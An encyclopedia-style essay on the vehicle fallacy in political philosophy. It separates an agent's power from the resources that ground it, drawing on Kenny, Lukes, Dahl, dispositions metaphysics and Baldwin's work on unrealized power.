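# The vehicle fallacy: confusing power with the resources that ground it

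## What is the vehicle fallacy?

The vehicle fallacy is the mistake of confusing a power with the thing that gives an agent that power. A power is an ability to bring something about. Philosophers call the thing an ability rests on its vehicle, such as money, weapons, votes or the alcohol in a drink. A writer who defines power as wealth commits the fallacy, and so does one who concludes that a state can win a war simply because its army is large. The vocabulary comes from the philosophy of mind and action, where the British philosopher Anthony Kenny used it in the 1970s. Political theorists adopted it in the following decade in their long debate about how to tell who holds power in a society.

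### Ability, exercise, vehicle and conditions

A bottle of whisky has the power to intoxicate even while it stands unopened on a shelf. When somebody gets drunk on it, that event is an exercise of the power. The vehicle of the power is the alcohol. Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, defines a vehicle as the part or feature of a thing that enables it to use an ability it has. In his own example, the brake mechanism is the vehicle of a car's ability to slow down when the driver touches the brake pedal.

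The whisky's power also has conditions of use. Somebody has to drink enough of it in a short enough time. Drinkers also differ, as the political scientist Keith Dowding (2008) remarks about this same example in *Power, Capability and Ableness*. These conditions are distinct from the vehicle, because removing the alcohol would remove the whisky's power to make people drunk, while removing the drinkers would only prevent that power from being exercised.

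A rich woman who wants a particular house offers another example. Her power is her ability to buy it, her money is the vehicle, and buying the house would be an exercise of the power. The conditions include a willing seller, a currency the seller trusts, courts that will uphold the contract, and no higher bidder. She may be able to buy the house for twenty years and never do so. Her power differs in this way from that of whisky, which intoxicates anyone who drinks enough. Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power*, follows Aristotle and Kenny in calling most human powers "two-way", because an agent can have every external condition in place and still choose not to act. Someone's failure to do something is therefore weak evidence that they were unable to do it.

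The social example also stretches Kenny's definition a little, because money is not part of the woman who owns it in the way that alcohol is part of the whisky and brakes are part of the car. In political theory, a vehicle is usually a possession like this, a resource that an agent can hold, acquire or lose. Possessions differ from parts because a thief can take them, a bank can freeze them, and their owner may have to give them up to use them. Someone who buys a house no longer has the money they spent on it, whereas a car still has its brakes after it stops.

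Ordinary speech treats conditions in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player, who has the specific ability to serve when she stands at the service line with racquet and ball. When she is miles from any court with no racquet, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the general one, because she has the training. Lukes reports a related distinction by the political theorist Peter Morriss, who used "ability" for what an agent can do across a range of standard circumstances and "ableness" for what the agent can do in the actual circumstances. Lukes finds these terms artificial and speaks of context-transcending and context-bound ability. His example of the context-bound kind is a voter whose single vote decides the result only because of how everyone else's preferences happen to fall.

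So if the owner takes the harbour house off the market, the rich woman loses a context-bound ability to buy it but keeps a more general ability to buy houses at that price. Both descriptions are correct, but an argument about her power will go wrong if it switches from one to the other.

Money can count as a vehicle or as a condition, depending on the ability in question. A penniless adult knows how to choose goods, sign a contract and pay, and lacks only the money, much as the tennis player lacks only a racquet. So money looks like a condition for the general ability to shop, but it is the vehicle of the ability that sets the rich apart from everyone else. The label matters little as long as one states the ability precisely, because the money and the ability are distinct either way.

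### From Kenny to Lukes

In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), in a passage Lukes quotes, Kenny observed that philosophers had repeatedly tried to reduce powers to something else, in two ways that they often combined and confused. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, reduced powers to their exercises, calling the distinction between the two wholly frivolous. If he was right, a power is nothing beyond the occasions of its use, and the unopened bottle has no power to intoxicate anyone until someone drinks from it. René Descartes, a century earlier, reduced powers to their vehicles by identifying the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. On that view, once one has given the size and shape of a body's parts, there is no further fact about what the body can do.

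Kenny himself was interested in the mind. In his account, behaviourism identifies the mind with its exercises in behaviour, and materialism identifies it with its vehicle, the brain. He rejects both views and holds that the mind is a capacity to acquire intellectual abilities and that its possessor is the human being. Many philosophers disagree with him about the mind, but one can use his distinctions without settling that dispute, as the political theorists did.

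Kenny (2010) holds in *Concepts, Brains, and Behaviour* that abilities are individuated by their possessors and their exercises, though they are identical with neither, and that vehicles are the underlying actualities that account for the exercises. To pick out an ability, then, one says who or what has it and what would count as using it. One refers to the vehicle afterwards, to explain how the ability is exercised. People who had never heard of ethanol knew that whisky could make them drunk. The same applies to social power. The residents of a town may know that one family can stop any building project long before anyone finds out whether the family does it through land, debts or cousins on the council.

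Political scientists had meanwhile been arguing about how to detect power. In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small group held the commanding positions in American corporations, government and armed forces, and that holding them mattered more than any decision the group took or failed to take. Robert Dahl replied that Mills had not tested this claim against any series of actual decisions. Dahl then studied New Haven, recording who prevailed on urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. Different groups won on different issues, and he and his followers concluded that no single elite ruled. Critics objected that this method measured power by counting victories, and so missed the power to keep a question from ever coming to a decision.

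Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) gave the discussion its philosophical vocabulary. For Morriss, power is a dispositional concept, like fragility. It concerns what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it. Parietti's *On the Concept of Power* (2015) traces the label "exercise fallacy" to Morriss's book, where it refers to the mistake of recognising power only when someone visibly uses it. According to Dowding, the companion charge is that anyone who reduces power to resources commits the vehicle fallacy.

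Morriss also doubted that there could be a general theory of power, because people's powers are too varied. Menge (2018) develops this point in *The role of power in social explanation*, saying that the abilities to lift fifty pounds, to read, to speak German and to get other people to do something rest on things that have little or nothing in common. If that is right, a vehicle-reductionist can't identify power in general with any single kind of thing, since one power rests on muscle and another on schooling.

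Lukes discussed the two fallacies together in 2005. He attributed the exercise fallacy to those, including Dahl, who think power can only mean causing an observable sequence of events. Lukes's first edition, in 1974, had also conflated power with its exercise, as he later conceded. He thought people commit the vehicle fallacy when they believe power must mean whatever goes into operation when someone uses it. His examples were sociologists who equate power with wealth and status, and military analysts who equate it with forces and weapons. He cited the American experience in Vietnam and postwar Iraq as evidence against them.

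### Three claims under one name

Someone who equates power with resources may be saying what power is, comparing two agents' power, or predicting what one agent can achieve. These are separate claims, and an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

The identity claim is that a power simply is its vehicle. Thomas Hobbes comes close to it in *Leviathan* (1651), where he defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good. The objection is that powers and vehicles are different kinds of thing. Kenny describes a vehicle as something concrete and more or less tangible, while an ability has neither length nor breadth nor location. The rich woman's money may be in a bank account, for example, but her ability to buy a house is not located there or anywhere else.

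This objection holds even when resources and power match perfectly. On an island where everyone accepts coins, prices are the same for all, and all the islanders are equally good at spending, counting coins would rank the islanders by purchasing power without error. The identity claim would still be false, because the coins would be distinct from what the islanders could do with them.

Much of what looks like the identity claim can be read charitably. Menge suggests that if abilities are distinct from their causal bases, then social scientists who talk about power in terms of resources are referring to the bases. In that case, "power" may be a poor choice of word, but they need not believe anything false. A problem arises when "power" means resources in the premises of their argument and ability in its conclusion.

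The ranking claim is that whoever has more resources has more power, and one can accept it while granting that resources and abilities are different things. Drinkers similarly compare spirits by the percentage of alcohol on the label, which works because a glass of the stronger spirit has a greater effect on the same drinker. Ranking people's power by their resources is less reliable, because people differ in skill and in the conditions they face. If the law forbids foreigners to buy on the harbour, a foreign bidder with twice the rich woman's fortune has less power over that house than she does. Dowding thinks resources can still be used to compare power if they are measured relationally, so that the worth of a sum of money depends on how much other people have.

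Another difficulty for the ranking claim is that "more power" may have no definite meaning until somebody weighs outcomes against one another. Lukes imagines two government ministers. One can push through a single policy to which he is fully committed but can win on nothing else, while his colleague can win on several issues. Other things being equal, the colleague has more power, but the single policy might matter more than all the issues the colleague can win. Lukes also says that a judge who can impose a death sentence has greater power than one who cannot, and he concludes that assessments of overall power always involve value judgments. A table of fortunes may therefore rank people exactly even though their overall power has no exact order.

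The inference from resources is the step from "this agent holds these resources" to "this agent can bring about this outcome". It involves no comparison and no theory of what power is. Written out in full, a good argument of this type would run:

1. The agent holds certain resources.
2. An agent with those resources can bring about the outcome if certain conditions hold.
3. Those conditions hold.
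4. So the agent can bring about the outcome.

An argument that infers an outcome directly from someone's resources omits the conditions under which those resources would produce the outcome, and the evidence that those conditions hold. For example, "She is a billionaire, so she can have the house" fails if the house belongs to a trust that may not sell. Adding the missing premises makes the argument valid, but finding out whether they are true can be hard. Lukes calls the question of whether an agent has a specific power clear-cut, but he adds that until the agent has successfully used that power, any answer rests on conjectures about what would happen if some factors changed and others stayed fixed.

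People make these claims separately. A general may know that an army is not the same thing as power, believe that larger armies are on the whole more powerful, and still refuse to infer that the larger army can hold a particular mountain province. An investor who has checked the price and the regulator's consent may soundly infer that a firm can buy its rival, without any view about the nature of power. A follower of Hobbes may define power as present means without predicting anything. Different evidence counts against each claim. A case in which the richer bidder loses counts against the ranking claim as a universal rule, but not against the weaker claim that the richer bidder usually wins. It also has no bearing on whether an ability is the same thing as a sum of money.

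### Resources as evidence

Lukes still grants that counting power resources "can be a clue to" the distribution of power, just as watching people exercise power can give evidence that they have it. Some clues are better than others, and a distinction that Kenny takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein helps explain why. A symptom is evidence that people had to learn by experience to connect with a state of affairs, as they learned that a red sky at night often comes before fine weather. A criterion is evidence that anyone who has the concept of a state of affairs must understand to be connected with it. Sunshine and a cloudless sky tomorrow, for example, are criteria of fine weather tomorrow.

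Kenny uses the distinction between criteria and symptoms to relate behaviour to the mind, but it fits power too. Repeatedly prevailing over determined opposition is something like a criterion of power, since a person who could not see its relevance would hardly understand the word. It can still mislead, because those who win the open contests may not be those who decide which contests take place. A bank balance is a symptom, because its value as evidence depends on what observers have learned about how balances of that size lead to outcomes for that sort of owner in that sort of place. An auctioneer who asks for proof of funds before admitting bidders relies on this kind of knowledge, and reasonably so, because the item's owner has already agreed to sell and everyone knows that the highest bid wins.

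## Why is an ability different from what grounds it?

Much of the argument over the identity claim concerns inanimate things. Metaphysicians call properties such as fragility and solubility dispositions, and they call the vehicle of a disposition its causal basis. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions*, a glass vase is fragile because of its irregular atomic structure. Nearly everyone accepts that the vase has this structure and would probably break if it fell, but they disagree about whether its fragility is anything other than the structure.

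### The category argument

Kenny warns against treating a power as a thing in its own right. People do this when they take the power for a part or ingredient of its owner, or when they find no such ingredient and imagine an immaterial one instead. Molière mocked this habit in *Le Malade imaginaire*, where a character says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". A chemist who separates opium into its constituents will find morphine, but will not find the power to cause sleep as a further constituent. If powers and vehicles are different kinds of thing, as Kenny holds, it is a mistake to look for the power among the parts, material or immaterial.

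In *Human Nature*, P. M. S. Hacker (2007) devotes a section to power and its vehicle, and calls the sense organs the vehicles of the perceptual faculties. A surgeon who removes both of a patient's eyes can put them in a jar. The patient also loses her sight, but the surgeon can't put that in the jar, because sight is an ability and not another object.

The category argument works well against anyone who takes a power to be an object or a stuff, such as the gold in a vault. But philosophers who defend identity usually claim, more carefully, that the vase's fragility is a property of the vase, its having a certain atomic structure, and that property can't be put in a jar either. Someone might likewise hold that a rich woman's power to buy a house is her having the money, not the money itself. The category argument doesn't rule that out.

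### One power, several vehicles

A better argument against the careful claim starts from the fact that different things are fragile for different reasons. Glass is fragile because of its atomic structure, other materials because of weak bonds between their molecules, and a house of cards because of the way the cards lean on one another. If fragility were identical to the atomic structure of glass, then by the same reasoning it would also be identical to the leaning of the cards. Two things identical to a third are identical to each other, so the atomic structure of glass would be the leaning of the cards, which is absurd.

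The same social power can also have different grounds. A landowner can stop a new road by refusing to sell a field, and a minister can stop it by refusing to sign an order. Both have the power to stop the road, although one has it through owning land and the other through holding office.

The metaphysician Stephen Mumford replies that the argument only refutes an identity between kinds. He thinks that a particular vase's fragility is identical with that vase's structure, and a particular house of cards' fragility with the arrangement of its cards. The landowner's power to stop the road could then be her ownership of the field, and the minister's could be his office, without contradiction. John Heil, another metaphysician, denies that all fragile things share one property. He thinks "fragile" is a loose word for a range of similar properties, each with its own basis. This also avoids the contradiction,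 but it means that the landowner and the minister don't strictly have the same power, even though an engineer planning the road needs both of them to let it go ahead.

Mumford's version has a problem when one object has two sufficient vehicles at once. A pill might contain lethal doses of two different poisons. Its deadliness can hardly be identical with its containing one of them, since the other is equally sufficient. If its deadliness is instead the presence of both, then removing one poison would destroy that deadliness and replace it with a new one, which is odd because the pill would be deadly throughout. The same puzzle arises for a buyer who has the full price of a house in each of two banks. If one bank fails, she can still buy the house, and it seems natural to say that she has kept the same ability.

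### The key and the lock

A thing can also lose a power while the power's vehicle stays the same. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, adapting a case from the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle, considers a key that has the power to open his front door. If somebody replaces the lock with one of a different kind, the key loses that power, although the key itself has not changed.

Those who think powers are internal to the things that have them answer that the key never had the power to open that particular door, only the power to open locks of a certain type, which it still has. Jennifer McKitrick finds this reply unhelpful. The key did seem to have the power to open the front door, and its owner cares about that door, not about locks of that type. She also gives weight, visibility and vulnerability as examples of dispositions that depend on a thing's surroundings.

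McKitrick's point also applies to money. When a government withdraws a banknote from circulation, the paper and ink stay the same, but the holder can no longer buy bread with it. Even if the note keeps its power to buy bread wherever people accept notes of that design, the holder can't use that power where people refuse them. Much social power resembles the key's power to open one door, because it depends on what other people accept, own or are allowed to do.

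However, a power can survive when something blocks its exercise. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, although it won't break when it falls. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, recalls J. L. Austin's example of an able golfer who misses a putt because a gust of wind carries the ball away. The golfer never lost the ability to sink it. So an observer who sees an agent fail has to find out whether the obstacle removed the ability, as a new lock would, or only blocked its exercise, as the wind did.

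A defender of identity could also enlarge the vehicle, saying that the power to open the front door might be identical with a state of the key and the lock together. This is consistent, but it gives up the idea that one can identify the power by examining the key alone.

### Quine and Armstrong

Not knowing that two things are identical isn't evidence that they are distinct. People knew about water long before they knew about H2O, and water is H2O. So the fact that drinkers knew what whisky could do without having heard of ethanol is, as it stands, a weak argument that powers are distinct from their vehicles.

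The American philosopher W. V. Quine drew the opposite lesson from such cases. In 1960 he granted that people talked of solubility before anyone could explain it, but he thought they could do so because they already believed that some hidden trait of the substance accounted for its dissolving. Chemists later identified the trait. His view resembles the reduction of powers to vehicles that Kenny found in Descartes.

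Quine's motive was a distrust of sentences about what would happen if things were otherwise. One of his examples, borrowed from Nelson Goodman, is a pair of claims about what Caesar would do if he were in command in a modern war. Would he use the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can seem right, depending on which facts about Caesar and the war one holds fixed. "This lump would dissolve if it were in water" has the same grammatical form, but Quine thought it far better behaved, because a theory of hidden structure stands behind it. He proposed to replace "x is soluble" with a sentence that contains no "would":

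There is some y such that x and y are alike in molecular structure, and y dissolves.

On Quine's proposal, a dry sugar lump counts as soluble because other lumps with its structure dissolve at some time. The proposal also allows different vehicles to ground the same ability. Salt differs from sugar in structure, but it counts as soluble because other salt dissolves. Quine wanted a sentence that would serve the purposes of the original in science, and did not claim that the two had the same meaning.

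A thing can be soluble even when Quine's sentence is false of it. Suppose a laboratory makes a single grain of a new compound and burns it before anybody puts it in water. If nothing else ever has that structure, Quine's sentence is false of the grain, even if the grain would have dissolved readily. A defender can broaden "alike in molecular structure" to cover compounds that resemble the new one in the relevant respects. But the relevant respects are those that would make a thing dissolve, so this brings back the "would" that Quine wanted to remove.

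Quine noted a second limit, which matters more for social power. The further a disposition is from anything like molecular structure, the more our talk of it depends on a vague assumption that other things are equal. Chemists know which similarities between two lumps of sugar matter for dissolving, but economists have no comparable theory of which similarities between two millionaires guarantee that if one can buy a newspaper, so can the other. Claims about what a rich man could do therefore depend on this assumption more than claims about sugar dissolving, but less than hypothetical claims about Caesar.

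The philosopher David Armstrong defended identity more directly in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). According to *Dispositions, states and causes*, an article on his view, he held that an object has a disposition when it is in a state that causes the disposition's manifestations, or would cause them if there were any. One must be able, at least in principle, to describe that state without mentioning the disposition. Armstrong then identified the disposition with the state.

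He had several reasons for identifying brittleness with its physical basis. People say that brittleness has turned out to be a certain molecular pattern, and the simplest explanation is that they are right. Identifying the two also means fewer kinds of property in the world, and it avoids what he regarded as a mystery, a basic feature of nature that somehow points towards events that may never happen. His most direct argument defines brittleness as whatever property makes brittle things shatter when struck. Investigation shows that a certain microstructure does this, so brittleness is that microstructure. Similarly, the mayor of a town is by definition whoever holds a certain office. If Maria Lopez holds that office, she and the mayor are the same person.

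### The reply of Prior, Pargetter and Jackson

Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, in *Three Theses about Dispositions* (1982), accepted that every disposition has a causal basis but denied that it is identical with that basis. They used the argument from several vehicles, and they added a second argument that turns on a concession of Armstrong's. He allowed that brittleness might have had a different basis, just as somebody else might have been mayor. Their argument against him runs as follows, with "α" standing for the microstructure that makes a particular glass brittle:

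1. "Brittleness" and "having α" are both names of properties, and each picks out the same property in every possible situation.
2. If two such names pick out the same property in the actual world, they pick out the same property in every possible situation.
3. There are possible situations in which something is brittle without having α.
4. In those situations the two names pick out different properties.
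5. So they pick out different properties in the actual world too, and brittleness is not the same property as having α.

The second step comes from Saul Kripke, who argued in the 1970s that an identity between names of this type is necessary if true. Armstrong conceded the third step. A follower of his could still reject the first and hold that "brittleness" works like "the mayor", which picks out different people in different situations. The argument therefore challenges Armstrong's view but does not quite refute it.

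The argument also needs a reason to treat brittleness differently from heat. Kripke held that heat is necessarily the motion of molecules, and that people who think they are imagining heat without such motion are really imagining something else causing the sensation of heat. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson thought that people who imagine brittleness without α are not making a similar mistake. The sensation is only an outward sign of heat, whereas breaking when dropped is part of what it means to be fragile or brittle. Anything that would break in the right way when dropped is fragile, whatever its microstructure.

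That answer defines fragility by what would happen if the object fell, and such definitions face well-known counterexamples. The glass in bubble wrap is fragile but wouldn't break if it fell. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson themselves imagined the opposite case, a cup of toughened glass that isn't fragile but that a demon will shatter with lightning if anyone knocks it over. They said that being struck by lightning was the wrong way of breaking. But this reply separates the outward sign from the disposition, much as the sensation of heat is separate from heat itself, and a defender of identity can use that distinction.

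Prior held that fragility is a second-order property, distinct from the microstructure. It is the property of having some property or other that makes a thing break when it is dropped. Fragility is like a town's having a mayor, rather than like being Maria Lopez, because two towns can both have a mayor although different people hold the office. Prior's view allows fragility to have different vehicles in different things, without adding anything mysterious to the vase.

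Distinguishing a disposition from what grounds it leads to the third thesis in *Three Theses about Dispositions*, that dispositions are not causally active. A vase's microstructure and its fall are enough to explain why it broke, so its fragility plays no further causal role. This seems to conflict with the ordinary remark that the vase broke because it was fragile. One can resist the conclusion by saying, with Jonathan Schaffer, that an event often has more than one sufficient cause. Or one can accept it and treat the remark as a less detailed explanation, meaning that something about the vase made it break, without specifying what.

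None of this refutes Mumford, who agrees that kinds of disposition are not kinds of structure and identifies only particular dispositions with particular states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the argument from names might work against him too, and notes that he says little to explain why it wouldn't. It is therefore hard to defend equating a general power with one kind of vehicle, but particular powers may still be identical to particular states.

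### Ability and ableness

Before identifying a power with a state, one has to decide how much of the world the state includes. Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness helps with this. Suppose a good cook comes home and finds no food in the house. She has the ability to make an omelette, since she would succeed if she had eggs, a pan and a working stove, but she lacks the ableness because she has no eggs. If a neighbour brings her some, she gains the ableness without having learned anything, much as the key would regain its power over the front door if the owner put back the old lock.

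The neighbour has never learned to cook. He had the eggs all evening, and a better kitchen than hers, but he still could not have made the omelette. He had the resources she was missing, without the ability or the ableness.

Whether someone has an ableness can depend on the time allowed. If the cook has no eggs but has money and a nearby shop is open, she is able to make an omelette within the hour, but not within five minutes. Whether her ability or her ableness is relevant also depends on who is asking. A restaurant owner who wants to hire her is interested in her ability and expects to supply the eggs, while a hungry guest wants to know about her ableness. For Vetter, abilities differ from opportunities because they are stable. An agent can rely on an ability in many different situations, even while it is unused.

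Kadri Vihvelin makes a related distinction between narrow and wide abilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on abilities. A narrow ability depends only on an agent's internal makeup, so an exact duplicate of the cook would share it. A wide ability also depends on the agent's surroundings. This distinction is not quite the same as Morriss's, because a cook with a high fever may lack even the narrow ability to make an omelette this evening but still be someone who can cook.

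The vehicle depends on which power is in question. The cook's ability rests on her hands and on what years of practice have done to her brain. Her ableness rests on these and also on the eggs, the pan and the gas supply. Anyone who identifies her power with its vehicle therefore has to say which power they mean, and if they mean her ableness, the vehicle includes things outside her body.

### Structure and inventory

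Even if Mumford is right that every particular power is identical with some physical state, it would not follow that one can measure an agent's power by counting what the agent owns. Diamond and graphite both consist of carbon atoms, but diamond is much harder because its atoms bond differently. Armstrong would have identified the hardness with the bonding, but counting the carbon atoms in a diamond and in a pencil lead would still not show which could scratch the other.

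The states that ground human powers also depend on how people and things are organised, much of which a list of possessions would leave out. An orchestra's ability to perform a symphony depends on its players' training, rehearsal and habit of following a conductor. A hundred strangers with the same instruments could not get through the first page. Similarly, a bank can pay a supplier abroad partly because its clerks are authorised to send the payment and other banks honour their instructions, and neither fact adds to the money in its accounts.

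Abilities also differ in quality. Vetter observes that while one glass is simply more fragile than another, one person can be better able to play the piano than another, which means playing well. Two pianists may own the same model of piano and differ greatly in how well they play.

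## Why can equal resources give unequal power?

Suppose that residents' groups in several towns each want a referendum on a plan to close the local library, and that the law in every town requires 1,000 valid signatures. Two groups with equal budgets may not both be able to force a vote. One may have better canvassers, or work in a town where more residents are on the electoral roll, or face a well-funded campaign against it. A schema brings these factors together:

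Pᵢ = F(rᵢ, sᵢ, cᵢ, r₋ᵢ)

Pᵢ is what agent i can bring about, rᵢ is the agent's own resources, sᵢ is its skill in using them, cᵢ is the circumstances in which it acts, and r₋ᵢ is the resources of other people who affect the result. F is the process that turns resources, skill and circumstances into an outcome, and it differs between outcomes. Anyone who ranks agents by counting their resources uses only rᵢ.

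We assume for now that extra resources never harm an agent. Counting resources will then never rank the less powerful of two agents first if the other factors that affect their power are equal or also favour the agent with more resources. If some of those factors favour the agent with fewer resources, the count may still be right, because a large enough lead in resources can outweigh them, but we can't tell from the count whether it does.

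To put numbers on the example, let canvassers cost $20 an hour, and let opponents persuade one person to withdraw a valid signature for every $20 they spend. A group then ends up with:

valid signatures = (budget ÷ 20) × signatures per hour × valid share − (opponents' spending ÷ 20)

| Group | Budget | Signatures per hour | Valid share | Opponents' spending | Valid signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
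| A | $12,000 | 4 | 50% | $0 | 1,200 |
| B | $12,000 | 3 | 50% | $0 | 900 |
| C | $12,000 | 4 | 40% | $0 | 960 |
| D | $12,000 | 4 | 50% | $5,000 | 950 |
| E | $18,000 | 3 | 40% | $5,000 | 830 |

The first four groups have the same budget, but only A can force a referendum. B's canvassers are slower, C's town has fewer registered voters, and D has opponents. E has 50% more money than A but collects the fewest valid signatures because it has all three disadvantages. E would need nearly $21,000 to reach 1,000 signatures, while A would need only $10,000.

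Money often brings the other advantages, since a rich group can hire experienced canvassers and a lawyer to check the forms. That is one reason why counting resources works as often as it does. But money can also put the group at a disadvantage in other ways, for instance if news of a large donation provokes people into campaigning against it.

### Skill and the use of resources

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl defined the base of an actor's power as everything the actor could exploit to change what somebody else does. A president's base for influencing a senator might include the veto, government jobs to hand out, and personal charm. Dahl called the base "inert, passive" because it has no effect until the president does something with it, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto.

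He measured an amount of power by comparing two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A performs a certain act, and p₂ is the probability that B responds in that way if A does not. In Dahl's example, a student, Jones, has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it, the chance is still one in a hundred, so M is 0. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and M is 0.98. The professor had the right to fail Jones in both cases, but he used it only when he made the threat.

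The polite professor still has power over what Jones reads, because he could have made the threat. A professor whose threats nobody believes, perhaps because he has never failed anyone, has the same right as his colleague, but he can't get Jones to read the book.

The difference between leaving a power unused and lacking it also matters in reading *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl's study of New Haven. Dahl found that most citizens used only a small part of their political resources, such as money, votes and spare time, and he called the unused part slack in the system. He also remarked that one wealthy man might collect paintings while another, equally wealthy, collects politicians. If the art collector could have won over the city council but didn't care to, the two men differ only in how they use their power. If he has no idea how to approach a politician and could not find anyone to do it for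 him, they also differ in power, despite their equal wealth.

A group's effectiveness depends on its potential for unity as well as on the resources its members control, as Dahl pointed out in his earlier reply to Mills. Ten thousand tenants may together have more money than their landlord and still lose to him because they can't agree on a plan.

Hobbes came close to identifying power with present means, but he saw that wealth alone was not enough. In *Leviathan* he says that riches joined with liberality are power because they procure friends and servants. Without liberality, they expose their owner to envy, as prey, and don't protect him. A miser's fortune gives other people a reason to use their own resources against him. Hobbes's remark also implies that a count of someone's resources can fall while his power rises. A lord who gives away a third of his gold to win followers may end up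 with considerably more power.

### Resources for what?

Even a skilled agent with ample resources may have the wrong kind. The American international relations scholar David Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that nobody can say whether something is a power resource without first saying who is trying to get whom to do what. He took this idea from several earlier writers, including Harold and Margaret Sprout, who called such assumptions a "policy-contingency framework". Political scientists use "domain" for the people an agent can influence and "scope" for the things the agent can get them to do. A pleasant smile may get the boss's attention, but getting a raise may take a threat to resign. Oil and uranium were not power resources before people had a use for them.

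States differ in the same way. In a later survey, *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin suggests that Japan may have more influence on economic issues than on military ones, and that the reverse may be true of North Korea. To estimate Guatemala's potential power, one would have to know whether the issue was a border dispute with El Salvador or a trade agreement with the United States.

Baldwin also rejected the assumption that more resources never do harm. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would surely lose. Nuclear weapons also hinder a country that wants one of its citizens to become Secretary-General of the United Nations. Even in deterrence, where such weapons are supposed to be useful, some can make matters worse. Baldwin cites Thomas Schelling's work on first-strike weapons. If a country acquires missiles that could destroy its rival's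 missiles on the ground, the rival has a reason to launch early in a crisis, before it loses them.

Dahl's measure allows for such cases, because M can be negative. He imagines a son who would have stayed at home on Saturday morning, but who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. The father's request lowers the probability that the son stays at home from 1 to 0, so M is −1. If an asset works like this, an agent with more of it has less power over that outcome, so counting the asset ranks agents in reverse order of power.

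The value of a threat depends partly on what the other person wants. Stefano Guzzini (2010) points out in *Power analysis* that a gun gives its holder no power over somebody who wants to be shot. He also discusses a case from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in which a sentry aims a gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder stops, it may be because he is a soldier who routinely obeys sentries, not because of the gun. If he walks on and the sentry shoots him, the gun has failed to make him obey, although it has kept him out of the base. Whether the sentry had power over him therefore depends on whether the outcome one has in mind is making him obey or keeping him out.

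This limits what we can learn by comparing two agents' resources. Dahl said that people compare the bases of power because they suppose that different bases will produce different responses. If they could observe the responses directly, he said, the bases would no longer interest them for that purpose. Even someone who knew all the responses might not be able to rank the agents by power. Dahl could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought one could not say who had more power unless one was willing to treat the two relationships as comparable.

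### Why the strong lose

Strong states sometimes fail to get their way against weak ones, a familiar puzzle that Baldwin called the "paradox of unrealized power." His main example was the American defeat in Vietnam. *Grand Strategy* (2025), a paper from the American think tank Defense Priorities, describes the United States as repeatedly unable to turn its overwhelming military superiority into political success.

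Such failures have two common explanations. The first is that the strong state had the power and wasted it, through incompetence or lack of will. The second is that its resources were never suited to the task. Weapons that deter an attack on one's own country, for example, may do little to win over the population of another. Baldwin compares the first case to a card player who holds good cards and plays them badly, and the second to one who holds an excellent bridge hand in a game of poker.

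Baldwin preferred the second explanation, chiefly because the first lets analysts who overestimated a country's resources blame its leaders when it loses, however bad the estimate was. Guzzini says the trouble with this kind of analysis "is not that it is wrong, but that it cannot go wrong". Baldwin imagines an analyst who can't understand how a country with so many two-headed goats and so much smog could have lost a world war, and who decides that its leaders must have lacked skill or commitment. This is absurd because nobody thinks that smog wins wars, but the same reasoning about soldiers and bombs in Vietnam sounded respectable.

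A formula by Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, shows that adding terms for will and strategy doesn't solve the problem. Cline calculated a country's perceived power as

(C + E + M) × (S + W)

where C stands for population and territory, E for economic capability, M for military capability, S for strategic purpose and W for the will to pursue a national strategy. The Soviet Union came out at 67.5 units and the United States at 35. One reason for the gap was that Cline gave high marks for strategy to countries with clear plans for aggrandisement, 0.8 to the Soviet Union as against 0.3 for the United States. The formula therefore goes beyond resources and includes something like the second term of the schema. But Baldwin complained that it largely ignores whom a country is trying to influence and what it wants them to do. A country has the same score whether it wants to repel an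 invasion or to sell wheat.

Baldwin treated skill as one more resource, and he wanted analysts to include the probability of successful conversion in their estimates from the start. Suppose an observer reports before a war that one side's tank crews are untrained. If that side loses, its lack of skill is a good explanation. The same explanation is much weaker if it comes from someone who predicted victory and discovered the poor training afterwards.

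His own approach has a weakness similar to the one he criticised. If something counts as a power resource only when it suits the particular target and purpose, then power resources can never fail, because an analyst can always say that whatever seemed to fail wasn't a resource in that setting. Guzzini makes this point and adds that, as the account takes in more of the situation, it may end up describing single cases and predicting nothing.

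Baldwin's answer was that a framework can be as broad as the analyst likes. An analyst might ask, for example, how well air power forces governments to give up territory in general, not just in one war. He also quoted the Sprouts, who thought that most of the millions of conceivable contingencies were too remote to consider, leaving a manageable number. This answer is reasonable provided the analyst chooses the framework before knowing the result. Baldwin's argument also leaves open whether larger forces usually win, which only the record of many conflicts can settle.

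### Money, votes and warships

If agents could exchange any resource for any other, it would matter much less which ones they held. A state with too many warships and too few allies could trade some warships for allies. Fungibility is how easily a resource that is useful in one area can be used in others. Money in a market economy is the standard example of a fungible resource, since the same euro can buy a meal, a haircut or part of a car.

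Money can be converted into many other resources because it is both a medium of exchange and a common measure of value. The owner of an oil field who would prefer a factory can sell the field and buy a factory. According to Baldwin, a country that can deter a nuclear attack will find it much harder to turn that ability into leadership of the developing world, because no market sets prices for political resources. The French theorist Raymond Aron had earlier objected, on similar grounds, to treating power as the currency of politics. As Guzzini explains it, economists can put people's different aims on one scale because money already does this in actual markets, but nothing does it in world politics.

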